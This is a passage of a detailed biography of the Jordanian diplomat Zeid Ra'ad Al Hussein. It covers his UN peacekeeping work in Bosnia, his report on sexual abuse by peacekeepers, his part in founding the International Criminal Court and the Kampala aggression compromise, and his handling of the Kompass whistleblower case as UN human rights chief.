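# Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein: Jordanian diplomat, UN human rights chief and member of The Elders

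## Education, Bosnia and Jordan's diplomatic service

Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein (born in Amman on 26 January 1964) is a Jordanian diplomat and a member of the royal family. He worked with UN peacekeepers in Bosnia and represented Jordan at the United Nations for most of the years between 1996 and 2014. He also helped set up the International Criminal Court, and was the UN's human rights chief from 2014 to 2018. He now runs the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, and belongs to The Elders, the group of former leaders and public figures that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007.

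People disagree about his record mainly because, as UN human rights chief, he criticised governments and politicians by name, often harshly. Admirers saw him as an official who refused to flatter states, while several of those he criticised said he had exceeded his mandate. His earlier career involved a related dispute over whether the UN and the states that contribute troops to it would answer for harm done by their own personnel.

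Most of that career took place in or around three UN bodies. The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and with a veto. It can make decisions that bind every state, and it sends peacekeeping missions. Every member state has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly, which controls the budget but whose resolutions are mostly recommendations. The International Court of Justice in The Hague does not try individuals, but decides legal disputes between states and gives opinions on legal questions from UN bodies.

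### Cambridge and the desert police

Zeid went to Reed's School in Surrey, took a BA at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in 1987 and completed a PhD in history at Cambridge in 1993. The alumni profile from Christ's College, Cambridge, *Prince Zeid Ra’ad al-Hussein*, and a college notice about a later honour both give 1987 as the year he arrived. Another of the college's pages gives 1982, which is almost certainly a mistake, since he was eighteen then and had not yet taken his American degree.

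His first publications, listed in European Forum Alpbach's conference biography *Prince Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein*, were a 1989 article on religious militancy in the Arab Middle East and a 1994 article on Jordan and the Suez crisis of 1956. According to the genealogical site Royal Ark, he received an army commission as a second lieutenant in 1989. He spent five years in Jordan's desert police, so the later part of his doctorate overlapped with his service.

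### Bosnia and the Srebrenica report

He came to the UN more or less by chance. In *Is it the toughest job at the UN?*, based on an interview with the journalist Imogen Foulkes, he recalled travelling to the United States with his brother and ending up in New York, where a friend told him that the UN was recruiting for the former Yugoslavia. In 2016, he said in UN News' *The moment we do not support the human rights agenda* that he could no longer remember why he had applied.

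Zeid worked from February 1994 to 1996 as a political affairs officer for UNPROFOR, the UN peacekeeping force in the former Yugoslavia, which brought him into contact with the Bosnian Serb leadership. He described this work in July 2005 at a New York panel marking ten years since the Srebrenica massacre, transcribed in Barkan, Gutman and colleagues' *Genocide and Aftermath* (2005). He said that one night, as his team drove back from ceasefire talks with the Bosnian Serbs, a car drew up beside them with the head of a child of four or five on its bonnet. He recognised the driver as a well-known war criminal. In a press profile, *U.N. Rights Chief Says He’ll Shine a Light on Countries* (2015), he added that someone had put a peacekeeper's blue helmet on the head.

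Srebrenica was a mainly Muslim enclave that the Security Council had declared a "safe area", with a small Dutch contingent to guard it. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran it and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Zeid moved to New York the following year as Jordan's deputy ambassador and pressed the UN to examine its own part in the disaster. The General Assembly asked for a report in 1998, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan issued it in November 1999. In it he conceded that the UN had made serious errors of judgement.

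It is hard to measure how much of this was Zeid's doing. David Harland, a UN official who worked on the report, told the 2015 profile's interviewer that Zeid was the one who "absolutely didn't let it go". Harland was a former colleague and plainly an admirer. Zeid gave a more modest account to the 2005 panel, saying that the UN was very reluctant to come clean and gave way after prodding "by a number of us". He was also dissatisfied with the Assembly session that followed, where about fifteen speakers made brief remarks and nobody discussed the findings. Bosnia's ambassador, Mirza Kušljugić, told the same panel that he had since sought a wider evaluation of the UN's conduct across the whole war, and that the Secretariat had cited a lack of money.

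The panel also heard the main argument in the UN's defence from Charles Ingrao, a historian of central Europe. He said the UN was only as strong as the Security Council's five permanent members, and that those powers had set up the safe areas in a way that ensured they would not be safe. Zeid partly agreed. He said the Council had passed forty-seven resolutions in a year and a half, many of them out of date by the time they reached the mission, and that the force lacked resources. He also credited the UN with keeping Sarajevo alive. But he had seen good people do excellent work under confused mandates, and others fail with every resource they could want, so he thought officials owed the victims an account of their own choices. He thought their worst choice was to avoid any clash with the Bosnian Serbs, which prolonged the war. UN officials had moved from calling the situation politically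 and militarily complicated to implying that it was morally unclear, though many people on the ground found it perfectly clear.

### Jordan's ambassador and the wall case

Zeid was Jordan's deputy permanent representative (deputy ambassador) to the UN from 1996 to 2000 and permanent representative from August 2000 to January 2007. He then spent three years as ambassador in Washington, also covering Mexico, and returned to the New York post in September 2010. During his first period in New York, he began his work for the International Criminal Court and led Jordan's delegation in a case that affected Jordan much more directly.

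In December 2003 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences of the barrier that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Such opinions are not binding but carry great weight as statements of the law, according to the Middle East chronicle Fanack. Jordan filed 155 pages of written argument. The US Embassy in Amman's cable *Jordan Submits Statement on Israel's Separation Barrier* (2004) summarises Jordan's opening arguments that the Court had jurisdiction and no compelling reason to decline the request. Jordan also argued that the barrier was unlawful where it ran through occupied land.

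Israel stayed away from the hearings but sent a written statement of more than 120 pages disputing the Court's role. The judges heard its defence of the barrier mostly from its opponents. Jordan, Belize, Cuba and Indonesia appeared on 24 February, and Belize's counsel set out the Israeli position in order to attack it (International Court of Justice, 2004). Counsel said Israel described the barrier as a temporary measure of self-defence under the UN Charter and considered the seizure of land proportionate to the number of Israelis killed and wounded in attacks. Belize replied that a state wishing to protect itself could build on its own territory or along the 1949 armistice line.

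The Court agreed unanimously that it had jurisdiction, and in July 2004 it found by fourteen votes to one that the construction was contrary to international law. Jordan had won on every main point, but Israel continued building.

### The 2005 report on abuse by peacekeepers

That same July, Annan asked Zeid to advise him on a scandal in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where peacekeepers were accused of raping and buying sex from the women and girls they had come to protect. Jordan was a large contributor of troops and police, and Zeid had been a civilian peacekeeper himself. Annan evidently hoped that governments would accept criticism more readily from one of their own. Zeid visited the Congo that autumn and wrote the report that Annan sent to the General Assembly as the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 March 2005 from the Secretary-General* (2005), soon better known as the Zeid report.

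In 2003 the UN's peacekeeping department had investigated allegations against 24 people across all missions. In 2004, after complaint procedures improved, it received 105 allegations, 80 of them against soldiers. Sex with people under eighteen made up 45 per cent of the allegations, sex with adult prostitutes 31 per cent, and rape and sexual assault 18 per cent. In the Congo a typical payment was one to three dollars, or food. Girls there told Zeid of "rape disguised as prostitution", in which the attacker handed over money afterwards to make the act look consensual.

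Very few of these cases produced results. Of 72 allegations in the Congo between May and September 2004, investigators closed 44 because they could not identify victims or witnesses, and they regarded only seven as fully proved. The legal position also made these cases harder to pursue. The UN's detailed 2003 rules against sexual exploitation bound its own staff but did not automatically apply to soldiers. The UN could send soldiers home, but they remained under their home countries' criminal law and only their governments could try them.

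Governments complained that UN inquiries ignored the presumption of innocence and produced material their courts could not use, and that the UN often withheld part of the file. Zeid wanted to replace the two overlapping inquiries then in use with a permanent team of professional investigators, independent of the missions and equipped for DNA and other forensic work. A military prosecutor from the accused soldier's country would join each case to make sure the evidence met that country's rules. Zeid also urged governments to hold courts martial on the spot, where the witnesses were and local people could see justice done.

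Zeid also recommended that commanders' performance reviews take prevention into account, but he warned against judging commanders by the number of complaints, since one who made reporting safe would probably see the number rise. A contingent commander who obstructed an inquiry would be sent home at once. The Secretary-General would write to the head of state of the commander's country to explain why, and the UN would recover what it had paid for the officer and put the money into a fund for victims.

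Zeid accepted that a decision to prosecute is "an act of sovereignty", so he did not propose compelling governments to hold criminal trials. They would, however, have to refer every well-founded case to their own prosecutors, who would treat it like any domestic crime of similar gravity. Each government would report to the Secretary-General within 120 days and every 120 days after that, and explain any decision not to prosecute. States that repeatedly failed to report would be named publicly. Zeid wanted the UN to refuse troops from any country that would not accept these terms.

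Civilian staff have immunity only for official acts, and the Secretary-General can waive it, but some missions operate in places where no court can hold a fair trial. Zeid suggested that a group of legal experts consider a new treaty for such cases.

Governments responded cautiously at first. The UN General Assembly's resolution of June 2005, *Comprehensive review of a strategy to eliminate future sexual exploitation and abuse*, "welcomes" Zeid's report but "endorses" the proposals of the Assembly's own Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations. In 2007, the Assembly revised the model agreement between the UN and countries that supply troops. The new text extended the standards of conduct to soldiers and included much of Zeid's clause on prosecution, including the duty to forward cases and report the outcome, but not his 120-day timetable.

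States were unwilling to give up control of investigations. The 2007 text gives the sending government the main responsibility for investigating its own troops, and the UN investigates chiefly when that government fails to act. Courts martial in the field remained optional. The legal experts drafted a treaty on crimes by UN staff and other mission experts, but governments never adopted it. Many thought it premature and preferred to extend their own courts' jurisdiction over their nationals. The UN did not set up the victims' fund until 2016.

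Zeid had anticipated some of this, writing that troop-contributing countries were often reluctant to admit wrongdoing in public and so lacked the will to try offenders. The complaints about poor evidence were real, but a national prosecutor on every team would have met them. Governments still chose to lead the inquiries themselves, which suggests they cared more about control than about the standard of the work. The UN was badly placed to insist because it has no army of its own and must ask governments for soldiers.

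### The 2006 candidacy and the Kosovo case

In September 2006 Jordan nominated Zeid to succeed Annan as Secretary-General. The Security Council recommends one candidate to the General Assembly, but first holds secret straw polls in which each of its fifteen members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". Zeid entered after the first poll and never came close to winning the Council's recommendation.

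| Straw poll, 2006 | Zeid: encourage | Zeid: discourage | Zeid: no opinion | Ban Ki-moon: encourage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | 6 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 28 September | 3 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 October | 2 | 8 | 5 | 14 |

Ban, South Korea's foreign minister, already had the support of nearly the whole Council when Zeid joined the race. Ban took office in January 2007, the same month Zeid moved to Washington.

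Zeid was ambassador there when he returned to The Hague on 9 December 2009 for a case that again involved him in the affairs of the Balkans. Kosovo had declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, and at Serbia's request the General Assembly had asked whether the declaration accorded with international law. The transcript from the International Court of Justice (2009) shows that Zeid began by urging restraint. He argued that Serbia had drafted a narrow question to get it through the Assembly, so the judges should not go on to decide whether Kosovo was a state or whether others had been right to recognise it.

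He then spent much of his speech arguing more broadly that the Kosovars were a people with a right to self-determination, and that Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution had given them equal standing with its republics. Belgrade revoked this standing in 1989 and went on to persecute and expel the Albanian majority. Serbia invoked its territorial integrity, but Zeid replied that the UN Charter protects a state's territory against other states, not against its own population. He also pointed to a 1970 General Assembly declaration that extends this protection to states whose government represents the whole people without distinction. In his view, a state that abuses part of its population, as Serbia had, forfeits the protection. He cited the Canadian Supreme Court, which had said in 1998, when considering Quebec, that a people denied any meaningful self-government might secede as a last resort. He said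 Kosovo had reached that point once UN-backed talks had failed and the UN's own envoy had recommended independence.

Serbia's lawyers answered that international law does not allow unilateral secession. According to the summary in the Serbian government's *Kosovo-Metohija's unilaterally declared independence jeopardises international order*, they added that the declaration breached Security Council resolution 1244, which had put Kosovo under UN administration in 1999, and that only an agreed settlement could bring lasting stability.

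In July 2010 the International Court of Justice found, by ten votes to four, that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. As Zeid had asked at the start, it ruled on narrow grounds, finding that no general rule forbids declarations of independence and that resolution 1244 did not bar this one. Jordan got the result it wanted, but the judges did not address the larger part of Zeid's argument, declining to say whether an oppressed people may secede as a last resort.

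### The Security Council, January 2014

Jordan joined the Security Council for 2014 and 2015, taking a seat that Saudi Arabia had won and then refused. It held the Council's monthly rotating presidency in January 2014. The president runs the meetings and may choose a subject for open debate, and Zeid chose war, its lessons and the search for a permanent peace.

He argued that the UN knows how to stop a war but pays little attention to the rival histories each side takes from it, which can help cause the next one. Jordan proposed that the Council send small teams of historical advisers after a conflict to help governments rescue documents, open archives and set up historical commissions. Zeid had been familiar with this line of thought for some time. He sat on the advisory committee of the Institute for Historical Justice and Reconciliation, whose director, the historian Elazar Barkan, had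 appeared with him at the Srebrenica event in 2005.

The debate on 29 January illustrated the problem. China and South Korea used it to condemn the Japanese prime minister's recent visit to the Yasukuni shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. Japan defended the visit. The Council took no decision on the advisers.

Zeid resigned that spring. The Jordan Times' *Prince Zeid resigns as Jordan’s representative at UN* reported that he would leave by the end of June at his own request; the foreign ministry gave no reason, and a local website cited unnamed sources who mentioned his health. In early June, Ban Ki-moon nominated him as High Commissioner for Human Rights.

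## Building the International Criminal Court

When Zeid came to New York in 1996, governments were already negotiating the creation of a permanent court to try individuals for the gravest international crimes. The Security Council had set up temporary tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, but each covered only one conflict. Zeid told UN News that there was "a very direct link" between what he had seen in Bosnia and his work on the court.

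A conference in Rome adopted the new court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 17 July 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Criminal Court Treaty*, 120 countries voted for it, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The United States rejected it mainly because the court could prosecute citizens of countries that had not joined. The court can prosecute a suspect who is a citizen of a member state, or any suspect if the crime took place on a member's territory. The Security Council can also refer situations anywhere in the world to the court. However, the court cannot take a case that a national court is genuinely willing and able to deal with.

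The treaty needed sixty ratifications to take effect, and by the end of March 2000 it had seven. The court had no rules of procedure, no budget and no agreement with the UN or with the Netherlands, its host. The Statute named aggression as a crime but did not define it. The Rome conference left the remaining drafting to a Preparatory Commission, chaired by the Canadian diplomat Philippe Kirsch, and gave it until 30 June 2000 to finish the two most urgent documents. These were the rules of procedure and evidence, and the Elements of Crimes, which lists what a prosecutor must prove for each offence.

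### The Elements of Crimes

The United States had insisted on the Elements. William Lietzau, a US military judge who drafted the American proposal, explained why in *Checks and Balances and Elements of Proof* (1999). The Statute contained more than ninety offences, and many used phrases that the negotiators of older treaties on the laws of war had deliberately left vague. Lietzau thought it unfair to try people for crimes that nobody had properly defined.

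He gave the example of a soldier who killed a prisoner but had never heard of the Geneva Conventions' term "protected person". The Statute requires "intent and knowledge", so a court that read this literally might acquit the soldier. The Commission dealt with this by requiring only that the soldier knew the facts that gave the victim protection.

Many delegations preferred to leave such problems to the judges, as the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals had done, and some wanted the court to develop the law as it went along. Lietzau admitted that most of the court's supporters saw his proposal as an unnecessary restraint or even a threat. He replied that the tribunals were temporary and dealt mostly with past crimes, while the new court would be permanent and judge future conduct. There was also a danger that states would use the Elements to narrow crimes they had already agreed on. Human Rights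 Watch complained in June 2000 of "wholly unacceptable language" proposed for crimes against humanity.

The Rome negotiators had tried to satisfy both camps. Under Article 9 of the Rome Statute, the Elements "shall assist the Court" in interpreting the crimes and must be consistent with the Statute.

Genocide by killing shows how the document works. The prosecutor must prove four things:

1. The accused killed one or more people.
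2. The victims belonged to a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group.
3. The accused intended to destroy that group, in whole or in part, as such.
4. The killing took place amid "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group, or could by itself have destroyed it.

One death is enough if the killer meant to help destroy the group. Someone who shoots a prisoner purely out of personal hatred may be guilty of a war crime but not of genocide. Someone who murders a neighbour in the hope of wiping out the neighbour's people would meet the first three conditions, but would meet the last only if others were doing the same or the killer had a weapon capable of destroying the group.

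Neither the 1948 Genocide Convention nor the Rome Statute contains that last condition, so here the Elements did narrow the crime. The Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court's *Discussion paper proposed by the Coordinator* (2000) limited the effect by explaining that the pattern could still be emerging, so that the first killers in a genocide would not escape. "Manifest" was an objective test, meaning that the pattern had to be plain in fact. The final text left judges to decide, case by case, whether the accused had to know about the pattern.

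The judges later gave the Elements more weight than the word "assist" suggests. In 2009, when they considered an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, the majority held that the court must apply the Elements unless they irreconcilably contradict the Statute, a position close to what the Americans had wanted.

Zeid's role in this is less clear than his official biographies imply. The Elders' *Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein* credits him with chairing the negotiations on the elements of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The report of the Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court (2000) names the Dutch diplomat Herman von Hebel as coordinator for the Elements and does not list Zeid among the coordinators. Zeid probably chaired informal talks on some of the offences while von Hebel ran the working group. Jordan also took a position, joining nineteen other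 Arab states in commenting on the American draft.

The Commission met its deadline. At the same session the United States sought special exemptions from the court's jurisdiction, which Human Rights Watch (2000) thought would expose the court to pressure from all sides. The chief US negotiator, David Scheffer, signed the treaty on 31 December 2000, as he recalls in *The United States Should Ratify the Rome Statute* (2023), but the Senate never approved it.

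### The first president of the Assembly

The Statute came into force on 1 July 2002. In September its members met for the first time as the Assembly of States Parties, which elects the court's judges and prosecutor and controls its budget. They chose Zeid as the Assembly's president.

Just Security's *The Current and Former Presidents of the Assembly of States Parties* lists his term as 2002–2004, while other accounts have it ending in 2005. The Assembly elects its president for three years, according to the International Criminal Court's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, so a term that began in September 2002 ended in 2005. The 2004 date apparently refers to the last of the three annual sessions he chaired.

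His first large task was to get eighteen judges elected. The Assembly voted by secret ballot in New York from 4 to 7 February 2003, with 43 candidates at the start and 85 states taking part. A candidate needed votes from two-thirds of the states present and voting. The candidates stood on two lists, one for experts in criminal law and one for experts in international law, and the court had to have at least nine judges from the first and five from the second.

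States also wanted a bench balanced by region and sex, but did not want to reserve seats. They agreed instead on minimum voting requirements, under which each ballot had to include a certain number of women, men and candidates from each region. Seven candidates were elected in the first round, six of them women, probably because far fewer women than men were standing and the rule concentrated votes on them.

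After that, progress was slow. Eleven judges had been chosen by Thursday morning, but the next four rounds elected no one. Zeid opened session after session by announcing which governments had withdrawn their candidates. Three more judges were elected on Friday morning, in the ninth to twelfth rounds, according to the United Nations' *Four Judges Remain to Be Selected*. The total usually given for the whole election is 33 rounds. UN News' *Elections completed for judges to International Criminal Court* (2003) counts 21 "on Friday alone", which fits that total if it refers to the afternoon.

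The resulting bench had seven women and eleven men. The Western European and Others Group had seven judges, Latin America and the Caribbean four, Africa and Asia three each, and Eastern Europe one. The Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, an American advocacy group, found that no other international court came close to this proportion of women, which it attributed to the voting rules.

The judges elect the court's president from among themselves, and in March 2003 they chose Kirsch. UN News says that Zeid "mediated" the choice. He had no vote, so his role must have been informal. The Assembly elects the prosecutor, and states wanted someone they could all accept. Zeid led the search, and in April they elected the only candidate, Luis Moreno Ocampo, an Argentine lawyer who had helped prosecute his country's former military rulers in 1985.

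Zeid coordinated the search for a prosecutor again in 2011, when a five-member committee looked for Moreno Ocampo's successor. The committee considered 52 people and gave states a shortlist of four. That December, the states elected Fatou Bensouda of the Gambia, Moreno Ocampo's deputy, by consensus. The process has since become more formal. For the 2027 election, according to the International Criminal Court's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*, candidates may apply directly, the Assembly will publish their applications, and the court's oversight body will look into any allegations of misconduct.

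### American opposition, 2002–2004

George W. Bush's administration campaigned against the court in its early years and renounced the American signature of the Statute in May 2002. It argued that US troops served all over the world and would be exposed to politically motivated prosecutions by a court the United States had not joined. Supporters answered that the Statute already had safeguards, above all the rule that national courts have priority.

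That summer the United States threatened to block UN peacekeeping missions unless the Security Council protected their personnel. In a debate on 10 July 2002, Zeid and other speakers told the Council that it was exceeding its authority. Two days later the Council gave way and adopted Resolution 1422, which barred the court for a year from pursuing peacekeepers from non-member states. In his *Briefing to the UN Security Council Arria Formula meeting* (2022), Zeid called the resolution "a disgrace". The Council had used powers meant for threats to international peace, and he could not see how a court for the worst crimes could be such a threat.

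The Council renewed the exemption in 2003. The following year Kofi Annan spoke out against a second renewal, and the Americans dropped it when they could not find the nine votes they needed. They had more success pressing individual governments to sign agreements not to hand Americans over to the court. Jordan signed one in late 2004, while its ambassador was still president of the Assembly.

### Aggression and the Kampala compromise

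Defining the crime of aggression took much longer. A working group under Christian Wenaweser of Liechtenstein agreed on a definition in February 2009. Under this definition, someone who effectively controls a state's political or military action commits the crime by planning, preparing, starting or carrying out an act of aggression. The act's "character, gravity and scale" must make it a manifest violation of the UN Charter. This requirement excludes border skirmishes and uses of force whose legality is open to serious argument.

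Zeid took over the talks later that year and chaired them at the review conference in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010. By then the main dispute was about who could start a case.

The Security Council's permanent members wanted the Council to decide whether a state had committed aggression. The UN Charter gives it that job, and a court cannot convict a leader of this crime without making the same judgement about the state. Prosecutors might also charge someone whose cooperation was needed to end a war.

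Most other governments objected that the five permanent members could then use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies. The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary but not sole responsibility for peace, and the International Court of Justice had already ruled on unlawful uses of force without waiting for the Council. These governments also thought it wrong for a political body to settle part of a criminal case before the trial began.

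New proposals appeared throughout the conference, "like mushrooms" according to *The ICC Review Conference Rollercoaster* from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank hostile to the court. Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland suggested that cases with Council backing start early and the others wait until many more states had ratified. The conference reached consensus on 11 June.

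Under the agreement, the Council can refer aggression by any state to the court. A member state or the prosecutor can also start a case, but the prosecutor must first ask whether the Council has found that aggression took place. If the Council has made no such finding after six months, the prosecutor may go ahead with permission from the court's pre-trial judges. The Council can still suspend any case for a year at a time, but it has to vote to do so, which means one permanent member cannot stop a prosecution alone.

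Zeid and his colleagues had formally preserved the court's independence, but they had accepted major limits on its power to try aggression. Unless the Security Council refers the case, the court cannot try aggression committed by citizens of non-member states or on their territory. Member states can opt out. The amendments also needed thirty ratifications and a further decision after the start of 2017. When states took that decision in December 2017, Britain, France and others secured another exemption, for citizens of members that had not ratified the amendments. The court's jurisdiction over aggression began on 17 July 2018.

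Under the compromise, the court could investigate war crimes in Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022, but not the decision to invade, because Russia was not a member and could veto a Security Council referral. Zeid urged the Council to attempt a referral anyway and to keep trying. In November 2024 five countries, including Germany and Costa Rica, circulated proposals to give the court the same jurisdiction over aggression as over the other crimes it prosecutes, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties. Members reviewed the rules in July 2025 but did not amend them.

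### Criticism from the court's founders

By then Zeid had also become a public critic of the court. On 12 April 2019 its judges refused to authorise an investigation in Afghanistan that could have covered American forces as well as the Taliban, partly because they thought it unlikely to succeed. Twelve days later Zeid and his three successors as Assembly president, Bruno Stagno Ugarte, Wenaweser and Tiina Intelmann, published *The International Criminal Court needs fixing* through the Atlantic Council.

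They wrote that they were disappointed by the quality of some proceedings, frustrated by some results and "exasperated by the management deficiencies". They wanted a small group of international experts to assess the court before it chose its next leaders. They also said the court should clarify its legal standards, adopt clear strategies for prosecution and end its internal squabbles. They blamed governments too for half-hearted support and "way too much micromanagement", and asked them to provide enough money and defend the court's independence even when doing so was inconvenient.

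An early campaigner for the court replied in The Jordan Times that the reproach was "unprecedented but not unwarranted". Human Rights Watch (2020) also accepted that the court had performed poorly, and thought this had made it harder for the court to win the money and diplomatic support it needed. Member states appointed nine independent experts in December 2019. The experts had held more than 270 interviews by June 2020 (Human Rights Watch, 2020), and in September they produced 384 recommendations. Appeal judges had meanwhile reversed the Afghanistan decision.

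Zeid was not satisfied for long. The Afghan inquiry had been on hold since 2020, when the Afghan government asked the court to defer to Afghanistan's own investigations. In September 2021 a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, asked the judges to let him resume it, but said he would prioritise the Taliban and Islamic State. In the 2022 briefing, with Khan present, Zeid said this priority was right only if the court did not markedly reduce its attention to coalition forces. He criticised the Security Council on similar grounds. It had referred Darfur and Libya to the court, but Russia and China had vetoed a referral of Syria in May 2014, when Zeid was Jordan's ambassador on the Council.

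### The court under US sanctions

The United States had already retaliated against the court over the Afghan inquiry. President Donald Trump authorised sanctions on court officials in June 2020, and his administration imposed them on Bensouda that September. Joe Biden lifted them in 2021. Trump issued a new sanctions order in February 2025, after the court sought the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. By autumn 2026 the United States had sanctioned thirteen judges and prosecutors, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane.

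On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that the order blocks the court's assets and restricts its dealings with Americans, but that a 180-day licence lets it keep operating while member states negotiate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Trump would never let the court prosecute Americans. He promised to dismantle the court "piece by piece", according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

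The legal argument has changed little since Rome. Washington says the court has no authority over citizens of countries that never joined, including Israel. The court says it may try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, and it admitted Palestine as a member in 2015. States routinely try foreigners for crimes committed on their own soil, which makes the court's position easier to defend, but the United States denies that states can transfer this power to an international body. Three of the judges are challenging the sanctions against them in court, as MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reported.

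The Elders, whom Zeid had joined in 2019, responded on 18 October with *Defend the International Criminal Court*, which warned that a court destroyed by one powerful state might never be rebuilt. They asked the European Union to activate its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, and urged member states to make sure the court could still use banks and other essential services. They also asked Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Niger and Venezuela to reverse their decisions to leave the court.

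The Assembly met in The Hague from 30 November, instead of in New York, because of US sanctions and visa restrictions. On 7 December its 125 members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to eleven states to negotiate with Washington, according to *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). They did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders. The sanctions are due to take full effect on 7 April 2027.

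## UN human rights chief, 2014–2018

Ban's choice needed the General Assembly's approval, which came within days, and Zeid took office on 1 September 2014. The High Commissioner for Human Rights is the UN's most senior human rights official and serves a four-year term, renewable once. Zeid's first instinct had been to turn the job down. He told Foulkes that he then walked around Central Park to think about it, which he called "probably fatal".

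He was the first Muslim and the first Arab to hold the post. Swissinfo's *Inside Geneva* calls him the sixth High Commissioner. Other accounts list him as the seventh because they count Bertrand Ramcharan, who stood in for about a year after a bomb in Baghdad killed Sérgio Vieira de Mello in 2003.

### What the High Commissioner can do

The General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner in December 1993. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Another one bites the dust*, UN officials had until then rarely criticised a country unless states had already voted to look into it, so governments with powerful allies usually escaped scrutiny. The High Commissioner can take up abuses anywhere without waiting for a vote.

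He works through his office in Geneva, OHCHR, which collects evidence, publishes reports and gives governments legal and technical help when they ask for it. He can write privately to ministers or speak in public, but he cannot make a government change a law, release a prisoner or let his staff into the country. He regularly addresses the Human Rights Council, a separate body of 47 elected states that debates human rights and can order investigations. He may urge the council to act, but he does not control it.

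The UN General Assembly resolution that created Zeid's office, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), left room for argument about how outspoken he should be. It required him to respect the "sovereignty, territorial integrity and domestic jurisdiction of States", but the same clause calls human rights a legitimate concern of the international community. He had to be impartial and hold a dialogue with all governments while also helping to prevent violations throughout the world.

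Governments also had financial leverage over Zeid, because their voluntary contributions paid for about 60 per cent of the office's work. Nobody had told him before he arrived that the money was running out. One of his first acts was to cut 50 posts, according to *U.N. Rights Chief Says He’ll Shine a Light on Countries*.

### The Kompass case

His worst crisis as human rights chief began before he took office and concerned sexual abuse by peacekeepers, the subject of his 2005 report. In May and June 2014, a UN human rights officer and staff from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, interviewed six boys in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The boys said soldiers near a camp for displaced people had sexually abused them or other children in return for food or a little money. Most of the soldiers they described belonged to a French force that the Security Council had authorised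 but the UN did not command.

The interview notes reached Anders Kompass, a Swede who directed OHCHR's field operations. In late July he told France's deputy ambassador in Geneva about them and handed over a copy with the children's names still in it. France soon sent investigators to Bangui. On 7 August, more than three weeks before Zeid took over, Kompass told the Deputy High Commissioner what he had done. She later said she had mentioned it to Zeid in October, when he was preoccupied with another suspected leak.

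Zeid learned on 6 March 2015 that Kompass was the source. The UN's internal investigators were already looking into a claim that Kompass had passed confidential information to a different government, and on 10 March Zeid heard that they would probably find nothing against Kompass. Two days later, at Zeid's request, the deputy asked Kompass to resign over the French disclosure, but Kompass refused. On 20 March Zeid raised the matter with senior officials in Turin, including the heads of the UN's oversight and ethics offices. He did not yet have the basic facts and mistakenly told them that the abuse had happened in Mali. He asked for a formal investigation on 9 April, and on 17 April the UN suspended Kompass on full pay.

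The UN Dispute Tribunal, which hears complaints from UN staff, lifted the suspension on 5 May. In *Kompass v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2015), Judge Thomas Laker found serious doubts about its legality. The head of the UN's Geneva headquarters had approved the suspension but did not appear to have authority over OHCHR's staff. The stated purpose was to protect evidence, but Kompass openly admitted sharing the notes, and he had already had a month since the demand for his resignation to destroy evidence. The interim order did not settle whether Kompass had broken the rules.

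Zeid complied but did not accept all the judge's reasoning. "I did not apologize to Anders Kompass," he told Schlein in *UN Rights Chief Defends Suspension of Sex Abuse Whistleblower* (2015). He argued that officials must take special care when passing on the names of abused children, and pointed out that French media had already made at least one victim's identity public. He also regretted that the blame had shifted almost entirely to the UN when the soldiers were French. The same day, he told reporters that France should have investigated much earlier, since people other than the accused must have known (*France should have probed CAfrica child abuse earlier*, The Peninsula, 2015).

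Ban had to appoint an independent panel, which finished its work in December 2015. The panel's *Report of an independent review on sexual exploitation and abuse* (United Nations, 2016) describes a "gross institutional failure". Nobody at the UN went to find the children until May 2015, after the press had taken up the story. The panel thought this undermined the case against Kompass, because officials who believed the disclosure had put the children in danger would have moved them. It concluded that he had acted within his authority, since sharing information discreetly with governments was part of his job, though he should have obtained a written promise of confidentiality.

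The panel found that Zeid had shown "a single-minded determination" to have Kompass investigated, and had assumed from the start that Kompass had a personal motive. Zeid had put the independence of the oversight and ethics chiefs at risk by drawing them into his meetings. But the panel cleared him of abusing his authority, because those officials were of similar rank and could be expected to make up their own minds. It did find abuse of authority by the oversight chief, who had opened the case without proper checks, and by two officials in the Central African Republic who had failed to act on what the boys said.

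In January 2016 the internal investigators closed the case. In a letter quoted by IBTimes UK, they told Kompass that the evidence "does not substantiate the reported misconduct". Kompass announced his resignation that summer, complaining of "complete impunity" for those who had abused their authority and of superiors who would not express regret. Zeid had told The New York Times that Kompass did "the right thing wrongly", according to IRIN's *Top UN whistleblower resigns, citing impunity and lack of accountability*.

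That argument has some merit, since the panel also thought Kompass could have protected the children better. But it does not explain why Zeid sought Kompass's resignation within a week, before anyone had investigated. Zeid's concern for the victims would also be more convincing if his office had tried to find them.

### Naming governments and politicians

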